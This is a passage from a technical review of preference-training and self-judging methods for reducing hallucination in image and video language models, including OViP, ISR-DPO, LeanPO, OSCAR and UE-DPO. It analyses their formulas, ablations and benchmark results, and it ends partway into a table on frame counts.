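Any advantage of fresh answers should grow as training continues, since fixed ones become more outdated. Liu and colleagues followed several methods through a second pass on the 7B model:

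| Training data | Second pass |
|---|---|
| Answers from the existing dataset | Index fell sharply |
| Answers sampled from the model before training | Index fell |
| New answers sampled from the model for the second pass | Index fell |
| Answers sampled at every step (online DPO, GRPO, OViP) | Index kept rising |

The third row is the most informative because its second pass used new pairs, so the result can't be explained by overfitting to repeated pairs. The questions were repeated, but the online methods repeated them too and still improved. This suggests that answers can become outdated within a single pass. Iterative training can still work. RLAIF-V greatly reduced hallucination rates over four rounds, though it scores only 1.4 on this index, which also takes into account what a description leaves out.

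OViP improved the 7B model only slightly in the second pass, from 9.6 to 10.0. Results improved on four of the five tests, but the LLaVA-Bench score fell by 2.2 points. The 13B model gained more, from 5.3 to 8.0.

The index fell at first for both online DPO and DPO on answers sampled beforehand, while OViP and GRPO improved slowly. Liu and colleagues think the model's answers are too alike at the beginning, so it forgets more than it learns until they become more varied. They support this by reporting that the number of different answers in a sample of 16 rose from 14.4 to 15.5 over 500 steps. But 14.4 out of 16 is already a lot of variety, and the number had reached 15.2 after ten steps. Variety in wording may also not be what matters, since sixteen differently worded answers can all contain the same hallucination.

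### What the image pairs add

OViP's loss is the sum of ordinary DPO on the answer pair and a comparison of the preferred answer under two images, much like the video comparison in VDPO. With $R$ again standing for the log-ratio, $y$ for the preferred answer, $m$ for the original image and $m'$ for the generated one, the image part is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta_1\left[R(y \mid x, m) - R(y \mid x)\right] + \beta_2\left[R(y \mid x) - R(y \mid x, m')\right]\right)$$

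The term $R(y \mid x)$ is the log-ratio without any image. The original image should make the answer more likely than no image would, and the generated image should make it less likely. But Liu and colleagues set both $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ to 0.1, so the two no-image terms cancel, leaving only the comparison between the two images. Either $R(y \mid x)$ has no effect or the code differs from the formula, for example by giving each bracket its own $\sigma$.

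This affects how to read the paper's comparison of loss functions, because one variant omits the no-image term. The table gives the index for training that started from the original 7B model and for training that started after a round of DPO. The two columns also use different data.

| Loss | From the original model | After a round of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answer pairs and image pairs (OViP) | 4.3 | 7.9 |
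| The same without the no-image term | 4.1 | 7.5 |
| Image pairs only | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| Answer pairs only | −2.3 | 4.6 |
| Image pairs in both directions | −0.3 | 6.6 |

If the formula is right, the top two rows use the same loss and differ only by chance. Leaving out the answer pairs makes an even smaller difference, so there is no sign here that they help. Leaving out the image pairs hurts far more, and the model trained from scratch ends up worse than when it started.

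But all these runs used fixed data sampled before training. In the timing experiment, online DPO, which trains only on answer pairs, beat offline DPO by at least 4 points, which suggests that answer pairs help more when they are sampled during training. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the full loss comparison with online sampling.

In the last row, the model's wrong answer serves as the correct one for the generated image. SymMPO also gives each image its own correct answer, but another model writes that answer. OViP generates the image from a short description of one or two differences, so the rest of the wrong answer may not fit the image, which could explain the poor result.

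Liu and colleagues also tried the term from mDPO that keeps the preferred answer from becoming less likely. Adding it increased hallucination with every loss they tested, whereas Deng and colleagues found that their own method did worse without such terms. Whether the term helps seems to depend on the rest of the training.

Another experiment compares three sources of rejected images for the 7B model:

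| Rejected image | Index |
|---|---|
| Random crop of the original | 9.8 |
| Generated from an invented description that contradicts the original | 9.2 |
| Generated during training from the model's own wrong answer | 10.9 |

Images based on the model's mistakes did best, but they beat crops, which take almost no compute, by only 1.1 points. The full method scored lower in the main results, at 9.6 after one pass and 10.0 after two, on what should be the same index. The paper does not explain this difference, which is about as large as the advantage over crops.

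Generated images may do no better than this because they differ from the originals in too many ways. A new picture of two bats will have a different background and lighting, so the model can tell the two images apart without looking for bats. Deng and colleagues criticize coarse alterations for allowing such shortcuts, and in their experiments edited copies worked better than AI-generated images.

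The printed instructions for describing the rejected images are also puzzling, because they call for an image that agrees with the correct answer and differs from the wrong one. In one example, the correct answer lists tomatoes and lettuce on a sandwich, the wrong answer lists egg and tomato, and the resulting description is of "a sandwich with only tomatoes and lettuce on it". That image would match the correct answer. Presumably the code swaps the two answers before filling in the instructions, since otherwise many images would be wrongly rejected.

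### Reference answers, a judge and an image generator

The OViP loop itself does not rely on a stronger vision model as a teacher, a point Liu and colleagues stress. But it needs a reference answer for every question, and the questions and answers come from the OPA-DPO data, which other models helped to write.

The judge is a 7-billion-parameter text model that never receives the image. Its instructions state that the reference answer may be incomplete and that a much more detailed answer should not count as very good. If the reference answer for a picture of a desk leaves out a lamp, an answer that correctly mentions the lamp can lose points for it. The judge cannot distinguish that answer from one that mentions a lamp that isn't there.

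Liu and colleagues used a text-only judge for training, even though they replaced the usual text-only judge with GPT-4o when evaluating models on MMHal-Bench because a judge without the image made too many mistakes. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, agree that on-policy data work better for images, but they warn that existing ways of labelling such data introduce further hallucinations into the training samples. In an online loop, an invented detail that the judge keeps accepting could also become more common in the preferred answers.

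Training took about 17 hours on seven A800 GPUs, with four for the model, one for the judge and two for the image generator. Apart from the model updates, writing 16 answers per question took the most time, followed by generating the images.

### Replacing the image generator for video

The answer half of OViP would work for video with little change. For the clip of the cup, the model would write 16 answers, and the judge would compare them with "The woman washes the cup and then pours coffee into it". Sampling would take longer because each prompt includes many frames. The reference answers would also have to state the order of events.

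The image half is harder. If the model writes that the woman pours the coffee and then washes the cup, the generator has to produce a clip of her doing both in that order. A clip that shows only the pouring would also make the correct answer wrong, but the model could reject it without learning anything about order. The woman, the cup and the kitchen should look as they do in the original, since video models learned more from rejected clips that resembled the original in the PaMi-VDPO experiments. Eight consistent pictures in the right order might be enough instead of smooth video, since PaMi-VDPO trained on 8 frames per clip.

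The clips would also need checking. OViP doesn't check whether an image matches its description, and a video generator can make more kinds of mistakes than an image generator. An automatic checker would need to reliably recognize the order of events, which video models often get wrong.

Editing the original footage would be enough for some mistakes. Given the times of the washing and the pouring, software could swap the two segments so that the wrong answer correctly describes the edited video. This only works if everything in the wrong answer is already in the video. If the model writes that the woman makes tea and the video never shows this, rearranging the footage won't help, and the loop would need a generator or a similar clip from elsewhere.

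An option that takes less compute is to use clips that aren't matched to the mistake. In OViP's comparison, crops did nearly as well as generated images. One could train on PaMi-VDPO's shuffled clips with answers sampled at every step, then run the same training with answers sampled beforehand. This would repeat the timing experiment on video without generating any frames.

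## ISR-DPO and OSCAR: models that judge their own answers

OViP needs a reference answer for every question and a separate language model to judge the samples. Having the model being trained judge its own answers takes fewer resources, but a model that hallucinates when it answers may also hallucinate when it judges. The main methods of this kind use more outside information than their names suggest.

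### ISR-DPO: a video model as its own judge

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ISR-DPO*, trained a video model with 7 billion parameters in nine rounds. The first round used LLaVA-Hound's supervised model and preference pairs, so it still depended on GPT-4V's captions and ChatGPT's scores. In each of the other eight rounds, the latest model did the following:

1. It wrote two different answers to each of 17,000 questions about videos.
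2. It wrote a description of each video, using the footage and its own description from the round before.
3. It received the video, the question, both answers and the new description, and chose the better answer.
4. It trained on the resulting pairs with DPO.

In this form of iterative training, the answers, descriptions and judgements were new in every round, but the videos and questions stayed the same.

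The description is meant to keep the judge focused on the video. When the model judged without one, it chose longer answers, and after nine rounds its own answers were longer and less accurate than those of the model that judged with descriptions. In one video, on-screen text gives the weight of a discus as 1.5 kg. The model trained with descriptions answered 1.5 kg, while the model trained without them answered 5, 5.5 and 6 kg.

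The table shows average accuracy, calculated from the published scores, on the video question tests that Zhang and colleagues built for LLaVA-Hound. Three of the tests use the same video sources as the training data, and four use other sources.

| Model | Same video sources | Other video sources |
|---|---|---|
| After round 1 (LLaVA-Hound pairs) | 75.5% | 66.2% |
| After round 5 | 82.0% | 71.1% |
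| After round 9 | 83.4% | 72.3% |
| After round 9, judging without a description | 82.0% | 70.9% |

Most of the gain came by round 5. About four-fifths of the gain also appeared without the descriptions, so repeated self-judging seems to matter more than the descriptions the method is named for. None of these tests counts hallucinations.

Ahn and colleagues also compared the model's choices with people's on 100 questions. The model agreed with people in 75% of cases when it had the description and 59% when it didn't, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the improvement may have little to do with the video, because the annotators were told to mark down answers that strayed from the question, and the description also made the model less likely to choose long answers.

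### How a wrong description affects the judgement

Suppose the model's description of the clip with the cup gets the order wrong, saying that the woman pours coffee and then washes the cup. The judge receives this description along with the two answers, and the wrong answer matches it almost word for word. If the judge relies on the description, it prefers the wrong answer, and DPO makes that answer more likely. In the next round, the model revises this incorrect description. It receives the video each time, so it can still correct the mistake, but both its training and the old description now favour the wrong order.

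Ahn and colleagues give an example in which the model did correct itself. It described the fish in a video as bettas in round 1, as goldfish in round 5, and as fancy goldfish, possibly of the Ryukin or Oranda variety, in round 9. Until the correction, the mistaken description would have counted against any answer that called them goldfish when the model judged it.

Revising the old description gave an average of 77.0% over the seven tests, compared with 75.8% for writing a new one from scratch and 76.2% for keeping the first description throughout. If such errors usually built up, revising should have worked worse than starting from scratch. On average, the revised descriptions seem to improve or at least do no harm, although these averages are little evidence about any particular kind of error, such as mistakes in the order of events.

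A second weakness is that the judge's instructions require it to pick the "most preferred (least wrong)" answer and do not allow a tie. If both answers have the order wrong, one still becomes the preferred answer.

### LeanPO: a hint instead of a judge

In *LEANPO*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoid the judging step by deciding in advance which answer will be better. A video model receives the video, the question and the known answer as a hint, and writes a reply. It then receives its reply and the known answer again, with an instruction to improve the reply. The improved reply is the preferred answer. The same model produces the rejected answer by responding without the hint after seeing an altered copy of the video.

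This resembles the approach of *Aligning with Your Own Voice* for images, because in both the model puts outside knowledge into its own words. The starting model writes all the pairs before training, so the method is not online.

This way of building pairs can fail because an altered video may still show enough for a correct answer, which makes both answers right. The instructions also ask the model to "enrich" only the preferred answer, so it could learn to favor a richer style. Wang and colleagues partly guard against this by switching to a loss that has no reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward, which removes the direct effect of length. They changed the loss mainly because of likelihood displacement, which they found to be stronger in a video model than in a text model.

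The table compares ways of training LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. Video-MME is a multiple-choice test of video understanding, and the DREAM-1K score combines the precision and recall of video descriptions.

| Training | Video-MME | DREAM-1K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 23.3 |
| DPO on LLaVA-Hound pairs | 41.4 | 19.0 |
| DPO with the known answer as the preferred one | 38.7 | 25.8 |
| DPO on LeanPO pairs | 42.4 | 26.3 |
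| LeanPO loss on LeanPO pairs | 43.6 | 26.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the pairs. With the same DPO loss, training on them gave better results than training on LLaVA-Hound's pairs on both tests, by a wide margin on descriptions. Precision, the part of the DREAM-1K score closest to hallucination, rose from 31.1 to 34.6. When the starting model was the stronger LLaVA-Video, however, precision barely changed (33.6 before, 33.5 after) and only recall improved, so the descriptions covered more of the video but were no more accurate.

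### Are models better at checking than at describing?

The remaining experiments all use still images. *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024), an early example, scores each candidate sentence by the probability the model itself gives it and by how well it matches the image, as measured by a separate model, CLIP. After three rounds, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image had dropped from 48.8% to 21.0%. Plain self-judging, where the model picks the better of two answers, reached 24.0%.

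The printed formula for this method gives the model's own judgment almost no influence. It multiplies the model's probability, which is at most 1, by 0.1, and the CLIP score, which can reach 100, by 0.9. A one-point difference in the CLIP score would therefore outweigh any difference in the probability. Yet in an ablation, combining the two scores worked much better than using CLIP alone, so the code probably scales them differently than the printed formula does.

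Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) base OSCAR on a more specific reason why self-judging should work. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, they argue that models make fewer mistakes when they check a statement than when they write a description. In their example, LLaVA-1.5 describes a clock on a wall where there is none, but answers "No" when asked "Is there a clock in the image?" A direct question gives the model less text to continue, so language habits have less influence.

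To measure this, they had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO photographs and used the dataset's labels to find objects it mentioned that weren't in the photographs. They then asked the model whether each of these objects was present and deleted the ones it said were absent. The share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of all object mentions that were of absent objects fell from 14.3% to 9.3%.

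These figures also show how often the check failed. Out of 1,000 mentions, 143 would be of absent objects. Deleting 55 of them leaves 88 in 945, or 9.3%. The model therefore denied only about 38% of the objects it had invented and confirmed the rest. It does much better on POPE, where its F1 score is 85.87. Self-judging is less reliable if, as seems to be the case, a model is most likely to confirm the objects it invented itself.

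The test also covered only objects known to be absent, so a model that answered "No" to everything would have brought the rate to zero. The POPE score makes that unlikely here, but a full test would also count how many objects the model denies when they are present.

### OSCAR's tree search

OSCAR looks for good and bad descriptions with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each point in the tree is an unfinished description, and each branch adds a sentence. One pass has four steps:

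1. Starting from the image and the prompt, the search follows the most promising sentences to the end of a branch.
2. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence, and a filter removes near-duplicates.
3. Each candidate gets a score.
4. The search uses the scores to update its estimates for all the earlier sentences on that branch.

In the first step, the search picks the sentence $a$ with the highest value of

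$$Q(s,a) + c\,p(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $s$ is the description so far, $Q$ the current estimate of how good the sentence is, $p$ the model's probability for it, $N(s)$ the number of visits to this point and $N(s,a)$ the number of times the search has tried the sentence. The second term is a bonus for sentences it has rarely tried. Suppose $c = 1$ and the search has been at this point nine times. It tried sentence A eight times, with $Q = 0.6$ and $p = 0.3$, and sentence B once, with $Q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.2$. A gets 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and B gets 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so the search tries B next.

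The actual bonus may be much smaller, because $p$ in the printed formula is the probability of the whole sentence divided by a power of its length. A 20-token sentence with a typical token probability of 0.63 has a probability of about one in ten thousand, which would make the bonus negligible.

The score in the third step has two parts. For the sentence-level score, the model is given the image and one sentence and asked whether the sentence mentions any object that is not in the image. The score is the probability the model assigns to "No". This question is harder than the one about the clock because a sentence can name several objects, so the test on 500 photographs supports this score only indirectly.

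For the whole-answer score, the model first completes the description. Software then extracts the objects it mentions and compares them with the dataset's labels. If any object is missing from the labels, the score is zero. Otherwise, the model rates the description from 0 to 10 for logic, fluency and lack of repetition, and the score is that rating divided by 10.

Suppose one candidate sentence has a sentence-level score of 0.9, but the completed description mentions a chair that isn't there, so its total stays at 0.9. Another candidate scores 0.7 and leads to a description with no absent objects and a rating of 8, which adds 0.8 for a total of 1.5. Looking ahead penalizes a sentence that is harmless in itself but tends to lead to a hallucination later.

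OSCAR takes two kinds of preference pair from each tree. One pairs the best complete description with the worst, and the other pairs a sentence on the best branch with the worst alternative that follows the same opening. A round yields 120,000 pairs for DPO, and the updated model then builds new trees.

### Three rounds, and where the supervision comes from

The table shows the share of Object HalBench descriptions that mention an absent object.

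| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 44.8% |
| Round 1 | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| Round 2 | 28.6% | 7.8% |
| Round 3 | 27.6% | 5.4% |

The 7B model made about four-fifths of its progress in the first round. Its coverage on AMBER fell from 49.6% to 45.7% over the three rounds. Chen and colleagues credit the later gains to the improved model producing better preference pairs. They did not train for three rounds on the first round's pairs, so some of the gain could come from training longer.

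They describe the method as self-supervision, but the whole-answer score depends on labels that people made for the COCO photographs. An ablation with the 7B model after one round gives an idea of how much these labels contribute:

| Scores used | Tree search | Descriptions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 49.0% |
| Sentence-level | No | 46.7% |
| Sentence-level | Yes | 45.6% |
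| Whole-answer | Yes | 44.0% |
| Both | Yes | 32.0% |

Without the whole-answer score, the rate falls by 3.4 points instead of 17, so the model's own check of each sentence achieves little alone. The labels alone reduce the rate by only 5 points, so most of the benefit comes from the combination, possibly because the whole-answer score is zero for every description with an error, however small, and only the sentence-level score can then separate the better ones from the worse. The ablation removes the fluency rating along with the labels. A run that dropped only the label check would isolate the effect of the labels.

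Chen and colleagues credit the tree search with the drop from 46.7% to 32.0%, but the run that reached 32.0% also used the whole-answer score. When both runs use only the sentence-level score, the tree search lowers the figure from 46.7% to 45.6%.

Some evidence suggests that self-judging can reduce hallucination more than this. Zhou and colleagues report that plain self-judging reduced the rate from 48.8% to 24.0% on the same base model in a similar test. In OSCAR's main results, a self-judging baseline without tree search reached 38.4%. The OSCAR paper does not explain why this is so much better than the 46.7% in its ablation. The baseline may have had more rounds of training or also used the labels.

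The label check is also almost the same calculation as the one in Object HalBench, which uses COCO's object categories too, so OSCAR trains on something close to the test's own measure. This cannot fully explain its success, because the hallucination rate also fell from 31.2% to 17.2% on AMBER, which has its own list of objects. But the check ignores anything outside COCO's 80 categories, including posters and mirrors, which Chen and colleagues give as examples of hallucinated objects. A video version would have a bigger gap, since a list of objects cannot be used to check whether the woman washed the cup first.

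### Learning from a stronger model's descriptions

Chen and colleagues also argue for self-judging because learning from a stronger model can do harm. In one picture, the stronger model mentions a floor lamp in the background and a computer mouse beside a laptop. A weaker model may be unable to make these out. If training rewards the weaker model for mentioning them anyway, it learns to guess, and it will add similar details that are not there when it describes other pictures.

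They tested this using supervised training without preference pairs. In each run, they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 descriptions from one of three sources. The table shows the results on AMBER's image description task.

| Source of the descriptions | Absent objects among those mentioned | Descriptions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, a stronger model | 9.2% | 62.7% |
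| LLaVA's own answers, unselected | 7.5% | 30.6% |
| LLaVA's answers selected by OSCAR | 4.5% | 15.4% |

Much of the rise to 62.7% may be due to longer descriptions. The share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image rose only from 7.6% to 9.2%. If errors were independent and each description named about five objects, 31.2% of descriptions would contain an error at the 7.6% rate, and about 37% would at the 9.2% rate. Reaching 62.7% at the higher rate would take about ten objects per description. The trained model probably names many more objects, as its teacher does, and is only slightly less reliable about each one.

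On POPE, the model only answers yes or no, so length cannot explain the results. After training on 2,500 of the stronger model's descriptions, the model scored lower than the untrained model, and its score fell further with more descriptions. This fits the explanation about guessing, although training only on descriptions might also make a model worse at short answers.

Outside text is not always harmful. OPA-DPO's fine-tuning step lowered the same base model's hallucination rate. GPT-4V's minimal corrections probably introduced few details that LLaVA had not tried to describe, so the harm seems to depend on how much the teacher adds.

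In the last row of the table, supervised training on 10,000 of OSCAR's selected answers gave a rate of 15.4%, slightly better than the 17.2% after three full rounds of DPO. The paper does not specify which round those answers came from. If it was the first, most of the benefit comes from finding good descriptions, and the preference pairs and later rounds add little.

### A trained classifier as the judge

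Yu and colleagues, who warned in their image study that labels for on-policy data can introduce hallucinations, attribute this to ranking. A judge that only decides which answer is better, as in ISR-DPO, can choose one that still contains an error, which training then reinforces. Yu and colleagues want every preferred answer to be free of hallucinations.

The judge is a separate classifier built from Qwen2-VL-7B. Given the image, the question and the correct answer, it estimates the probability that the model's answer contains a hallucination. For its training data, DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, labeled 8,400 LLaVA answers by comparing them with reference answers. LLaVA then generates five answers to each question. The one with the lowest probability of a hallucination becomes the preferred answer, and the one with the highest becomes the rejected answer. If all five probabilities fall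 on the same side of 50%, the question is left out.

The first of two training rounds uses reference answers from existing datasets as the preferred answers. The second uses new answers from the updated model. The table shows the percentage of answers that contain a hallucination in two image tests, for LLaVA-1.5-7B and for three versions of the second round that all use the standard DPO loss.

| Training | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
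|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 61 |
| First round | 48.7 | 50 |
| Second round, model's own clean answers preferred | 13.7 | 34 |
| Second round, reference answers preferred | 24.3 | 48 |
| Second round, no questions left out | 19.0 | 65 |

The last row supports the concern about ranking. When Yu and colleagues kept the questions with five bad answers or five good ones, the amount of data nearly doubled, but the model did worse on MMHal-Bench than before any training. Pairs of two good answers may also have contributed, since they train the model against a correct answer. The harm was much smaller on Object HalBench.

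The model's own wording again does better than reference answers. Yu and colleagues also try to prove that outside answers leave the model's main hallucination in place, but their proof shows less than they conclude. It covers only training that raises the probability of one correct word, with no rejected answer, and it compares the hallucinated word with words that are neither correct nor among the hallucinations the model favours. The hallucinated word stays more probable than those words, but the correct word can still overtake it. The final step also has the wrong sign. If the hallucinated word has a probability of 50%, the correct word 20% and a third word 30%, a small update narrows the gap between the hallucinated word and the third word, whereas in the proof the gap grows.

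This method needs a correct answer for every question, labels from DeepSeek-V3, and a second vision model, and it is not presented as self-supervised. The benefit is that its judge does not necessarily share the blind spots of the model being trained.

### Does self-assessment reinforce what a model already sees?

*IRIS*, an image method from early 2026, defends the use of a model's internal signals and proposes detecting hallucinations with the log-ratio that serves as DPO's reward. It argues that this log-ratio reflects the competition inside the model between the image and language habits, which an outside judge cannot observe because it receives only the finished answer. But earlier preference training shapes the log-ratio, so if that training favoured an error, the reward will too.

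Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*. They criticize methods that give extra weight to words whose scores change most when the image is blurred. Suppose a picture shows some men with ships in the background, and the model recognizes the men easily but barely detects the ships. Blurring the image then changes the score for "men" more than the score for "ships", so the extra weight goes to the word the model already handles well.

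Their method, UE-DPO, looks for words that the model should have taken from the image but did not. For each word $a$ in an answer, it computes

$$u = \text{logit}(\hat{a} \mid \text{clear image}) - \text{logit}(a \mid \text{clear image})$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the word that the model would choose if the image were blurred. If $\hat{a}$ is "people", with a score of 5 given the clear image, and "ships" has a score of 3, then $u = 2$. The model is still relying on its guess although the ships are visible. In preferred answers, UE-DPO gives such words up to 30% more weight. In rejected answers, it reduces the penalty on some words that depend on the image, so that the model does not unlearn correct details.

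With human-corrected image pairs from *RLHF-V*, this weighting reduced the AMBER hallucination rate from 22.9% with ordinary DPO to 17.4%. With the larger RLAIF-V dataset, the rate fell only from 13.4% to 12.5%, so the weighting matters less when the pairs are better or more numerous.

These experiments used fixed pairs, and the objection is about weights on single words, so it applies to ISR-DPO and OSCAR only by analogy. UE-DPO's measure of uncertainty also comes from the model in training, but it is not circular because the pairs come from outside, so the model does not decide for itself whether "ships" belongs in the answer.

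The analogy is still plausible. LLaVA confirmed about six in ten of the objects it had hallucinated, and a judge with that weakness cannot remove those errors by itself. The 7B model's small gain in OSCAR's third round would fit this explanation, though the 13B model kept improving.

Chen's team and Zhang's team also disagree about details that a model cannot make out. Chen's team thinks the model should not train on them because it will learn to guess, while Zhang's team thinks they need the most training. Both could be right about different cases, since better training can help with ships that the model sees but ignores, but not with a lamp too small for its visual encoder. Zhang's team acknowledges this limit in an example with people in the far background.

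Repeating the clock test after every round of OSCAR could check the objection. If self-judging mainly removes errors that a model can already detect, the share of invented objects that it denies should fall well below 38% as training continues.

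## Rewarding video captions fact by fact

OSCAR's label check covers only objects. Quan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Grounded*, train video models with a broader check that compares the objects, attributes, relations and events in a caption with those in a written reference caption. The feedback is online because the model writes new captions during training and each one is scored, though the videos and reference captions stay the same. The method doesn't need preference pairs, since the score alone determines whether a caption becomes more or less likely.

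### Correct relations, wrong details

Quan and colleagues first audited Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 200 samples that people created from AGQA-Decomp, a set of video questions broken down into simpler ones. For a video of a woman holding a red cup, the audit would check the relation (she holds the cup), the attribute (the cup's colour) and, last, whether there is a cup at all. Each check counts only the samples that passed the one before.

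| Video audit, Qwen3-VL-8B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Relation correct | 36.6% | 47.8% |
| Attribute correct, if the relation is | 59.7% | 78.4% |
| Existence correct, if both are | 78.3% | 92.1% |
| All three correct (product of the above) | 17% | 35% |

Quan and colleagues argue that a model that really understood the relation would get nearly all the supporting details right. The argument clearly holds for existence, since nobody can hold a cup that isn't there, but it is less convincing for attributes, because a viewer can see someone holding a cup without making out its colour. The existence figure before training also comes from only about 44 samples, the number that passed the first two checks.

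### Scoring one caption by hand

The first of the three rewards measures how far the sampled caption overlaps with the reference. A small language model extracts the objects, attributes and relations from both captions. Software then numbers repeated objects, so that a fact about the first cup cannot match a fact about the second. Each kind of fact gets the score

$$q = \frac{2m}{|U(y)| + |U(y^*)|}$$

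where $U(y)$ is the set of facts in the sampled caption, $U(y^*)$ the set in the reference and $m$ the amount matched. An exact match adds 1 to $m$, and a near match adds a similarity between 0 and 1. Each fact can match only once.

Suppose the reference is "A woman washes a white cup and pours coffee into it" and the model writes "A woman pours coffee into a blue cup on a table". Suppose also that the similarity between "blue" and "white" is 0.4.

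| | Reference | Sampled caption | $m$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | woman, cup, coffee | woman, cup, coffee, table | 3 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Attributes | white cup | blue cup | 0.4 | 0.8/2 = 0.40 |
| Relations | woman washes cup, woman pours coffee, coffee into cup | woman pours coffee, coffee into cup, cup on table | 2 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

With equal weights, the overlap score is 0.64. The wrong colour still earns some credit because the similarity measures how related two words are, not whether they contradict each other. As with OViP's judge, a true detail that the reference omits, such as the table, can lower the score.

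Adding "mug" to the caption would lower the object score from 6/7 to 6/8, or 0.75. The reference has only one cup, which "cup" has already matched, so "mug" adds nothing to $m$. If several words could match the same object and "mug" had a similarity of 0.9, the score would instead rise to 7.8/8, or 0.98, and the model could raise its score by listing synonyms.

The formula can still reward guessing. When the caption has missed objects in the reference, naming one more object raises the expected score if that object has more than a $q/2$ chance of being a match. At a score of 0.8, this threshold is 40%, so the model can raise its expected score by naming an object that is more likely to be wrong than right.

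### What the yes-or-no checks measure

The other two rewards come from yes-or-no questions. One set asks about the order and repetition of events (for example, "Did the woman wash the cup before she poured the coffee?") and is used only when the reference states an order or a repetition. The other set asks about objects, attributes, relations and who took part in an event. The model being trained answers both sets from the video, without its caption, and each reward is the share of answers that agree with the reference.

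This method scores captions indirectly, because most questions come from the reference and their answers don't depend on the caption. For the clip of the cup, as the main text describes the method, the questions cover both possible orders if the caption includes both actions, so a caption with the wrong order would get the same order reward as a correct one. The overlap score doesn't cover order either.

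The caption affects this part of the reward mainly when it contradicts the reference. If it wrongly says the cup is blue, the model also has to answer "Is the cup blue?", and the correct answer is "no". Suppose the model gets three of four reference questions right. If the caption gives the correct colour, the score is 3/4. If the caption says "blue", the score is 4/5 when the model answers "no" to the extra question and 3/5 when it answers "yes", so an error that the model can recognize raises this part of the reward.

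Quan and colleagues combine the three rewards by subtracting 0.5 from each score and weighting overlap by 0.15, order and repetition by 0.25, and the other checks by 0.35. The next table omits a common scaling factor and the order reward, which would be the same in each row.

| Sampled caption | Overlap | Factual checks | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| White cup | 0.051 | 0.088 | 0.139 |
| Blue cup, and the model denies that it is blue | 0.021 | 0.105 | 0.126 |
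| Blue cup, and the model confirms that it is blue | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.056 |

The correct caption still earns the highest reward, but only because of the overlap score. The penalty is largest for errors that the model judges to be correct. Self-judging alone misses these errors, but here the reference supplies the right answer.

The loss for the sampled caption $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -R\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid V, x, y_{<t}) + \beta\,\widehat{D}_{\text{KL}}$$

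where $R$ is the total reward, $L$ the number of tokens and the last term the KL penalty. A positive reward makes the caption more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The update changes only the probability of the caption's words, so it does not train the yes-or-no answers directly.

This method is a form of an older algorithm called REINFORCE and compares a caption's scores with a fixed 0.5, whereas GRPO would compare each caption with others for the same video. All three captions in the table have positive rewards, so each becomes more likely when sampled, including those with the wrong colour. Over many samples the correct caption should gain most, but a single update can favour an incorrect one.

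### Results on three model sizes

The main run used 1,891 videos from TemporalBench, a benchmark for fine-grained video understanding, each with one short caption. Quan and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on these captions for one pass, then ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning on the same videos. The table shows scores in percent before and after both stages, with 8 frames per video.

| Video test | 4B | 8B | 32B |
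|---|---|---|---|
| VideoHallucer | 51.4 → 55.8 | 55.7 → 56.8 | 62.0 → 62.5 |
| EventHallusion | 68.4 → 72.0 | 66.8 → 73.4 | 77.0 → 78.0 |
| TempCompass (time) | 71.0 → 73.0 | 74.1 → 75.1 | 77.2 → 77.3 |
| TVBench (time) | 41.7 → 47.1 | 47.0 → 48.0 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Video-MME (general) | 53.6 → 54.4 | 56.7 → 57.4 | 60.1 → 60.3 |
| MVBench (general) | 62.7 → 64.2 | 65.8 → 66.7 | 69.5 → 69.8 |

Every score rose, so the training reduced hallucinations without weakening general ability. But the 32B model gained no more than a point on any test, and the 8B model's only large gain was on EventHallusion. That gain amounts to about 27 more correct answers if, judging by the scores, it covers only the 409 yes-or-no questions. Captions improved only slightly. The 8B model's accuracy on VDC, a benchmark for video captions, rose from 44.0% to 44.8%.

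Some competing methods did better than Quan's on other base models. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ArrowRL, another reinforcement learning method, scored 69.0% on EventHallusion, compared with 65.8% for Quan's method. With LLaVA-OneVision, Season, which only changes how the model chooses words when it answers, scored 69.2%, compared with 64.2% for Quan's method.

The next table shows what happened when Quan and colleagues removed one reward at a time from the 8B run.

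| Rewards used | VideoHallucer | EventHallusion |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 56.8 | 73.4 |
| Without overlap | 56.2 | 71.3 |
| Without order and repetition | 56.6 | 71.5 |
| Without factual checks | 56.0 | 69.9 |
| None (original model) | 55.7 | 66.8 |

The factual checks matter most here. But they also carry nearly half the total weight, so removing them may have weakened the updates as well as changing what the model learns. Small changes to the weights made almost no difference.

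It is less clear how much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning. With only 189 videos in that stage, the 8B model reached 72.1% on EventHallusion, which is 5.3 points of the total 6.6-point gain. Like the other runs, this one started from the model fine-tuned on the full set of captions, and that fine-tuning could account for much of the gain. A chart in the paper shows fine-tuning alone scoring below the full method, but the detailed table of scores doesn't include fine-tuning alone.

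### More frames and the overlap check

Quan and colleagues also tested the 8B model with more frames per video.

| Video test | 8 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
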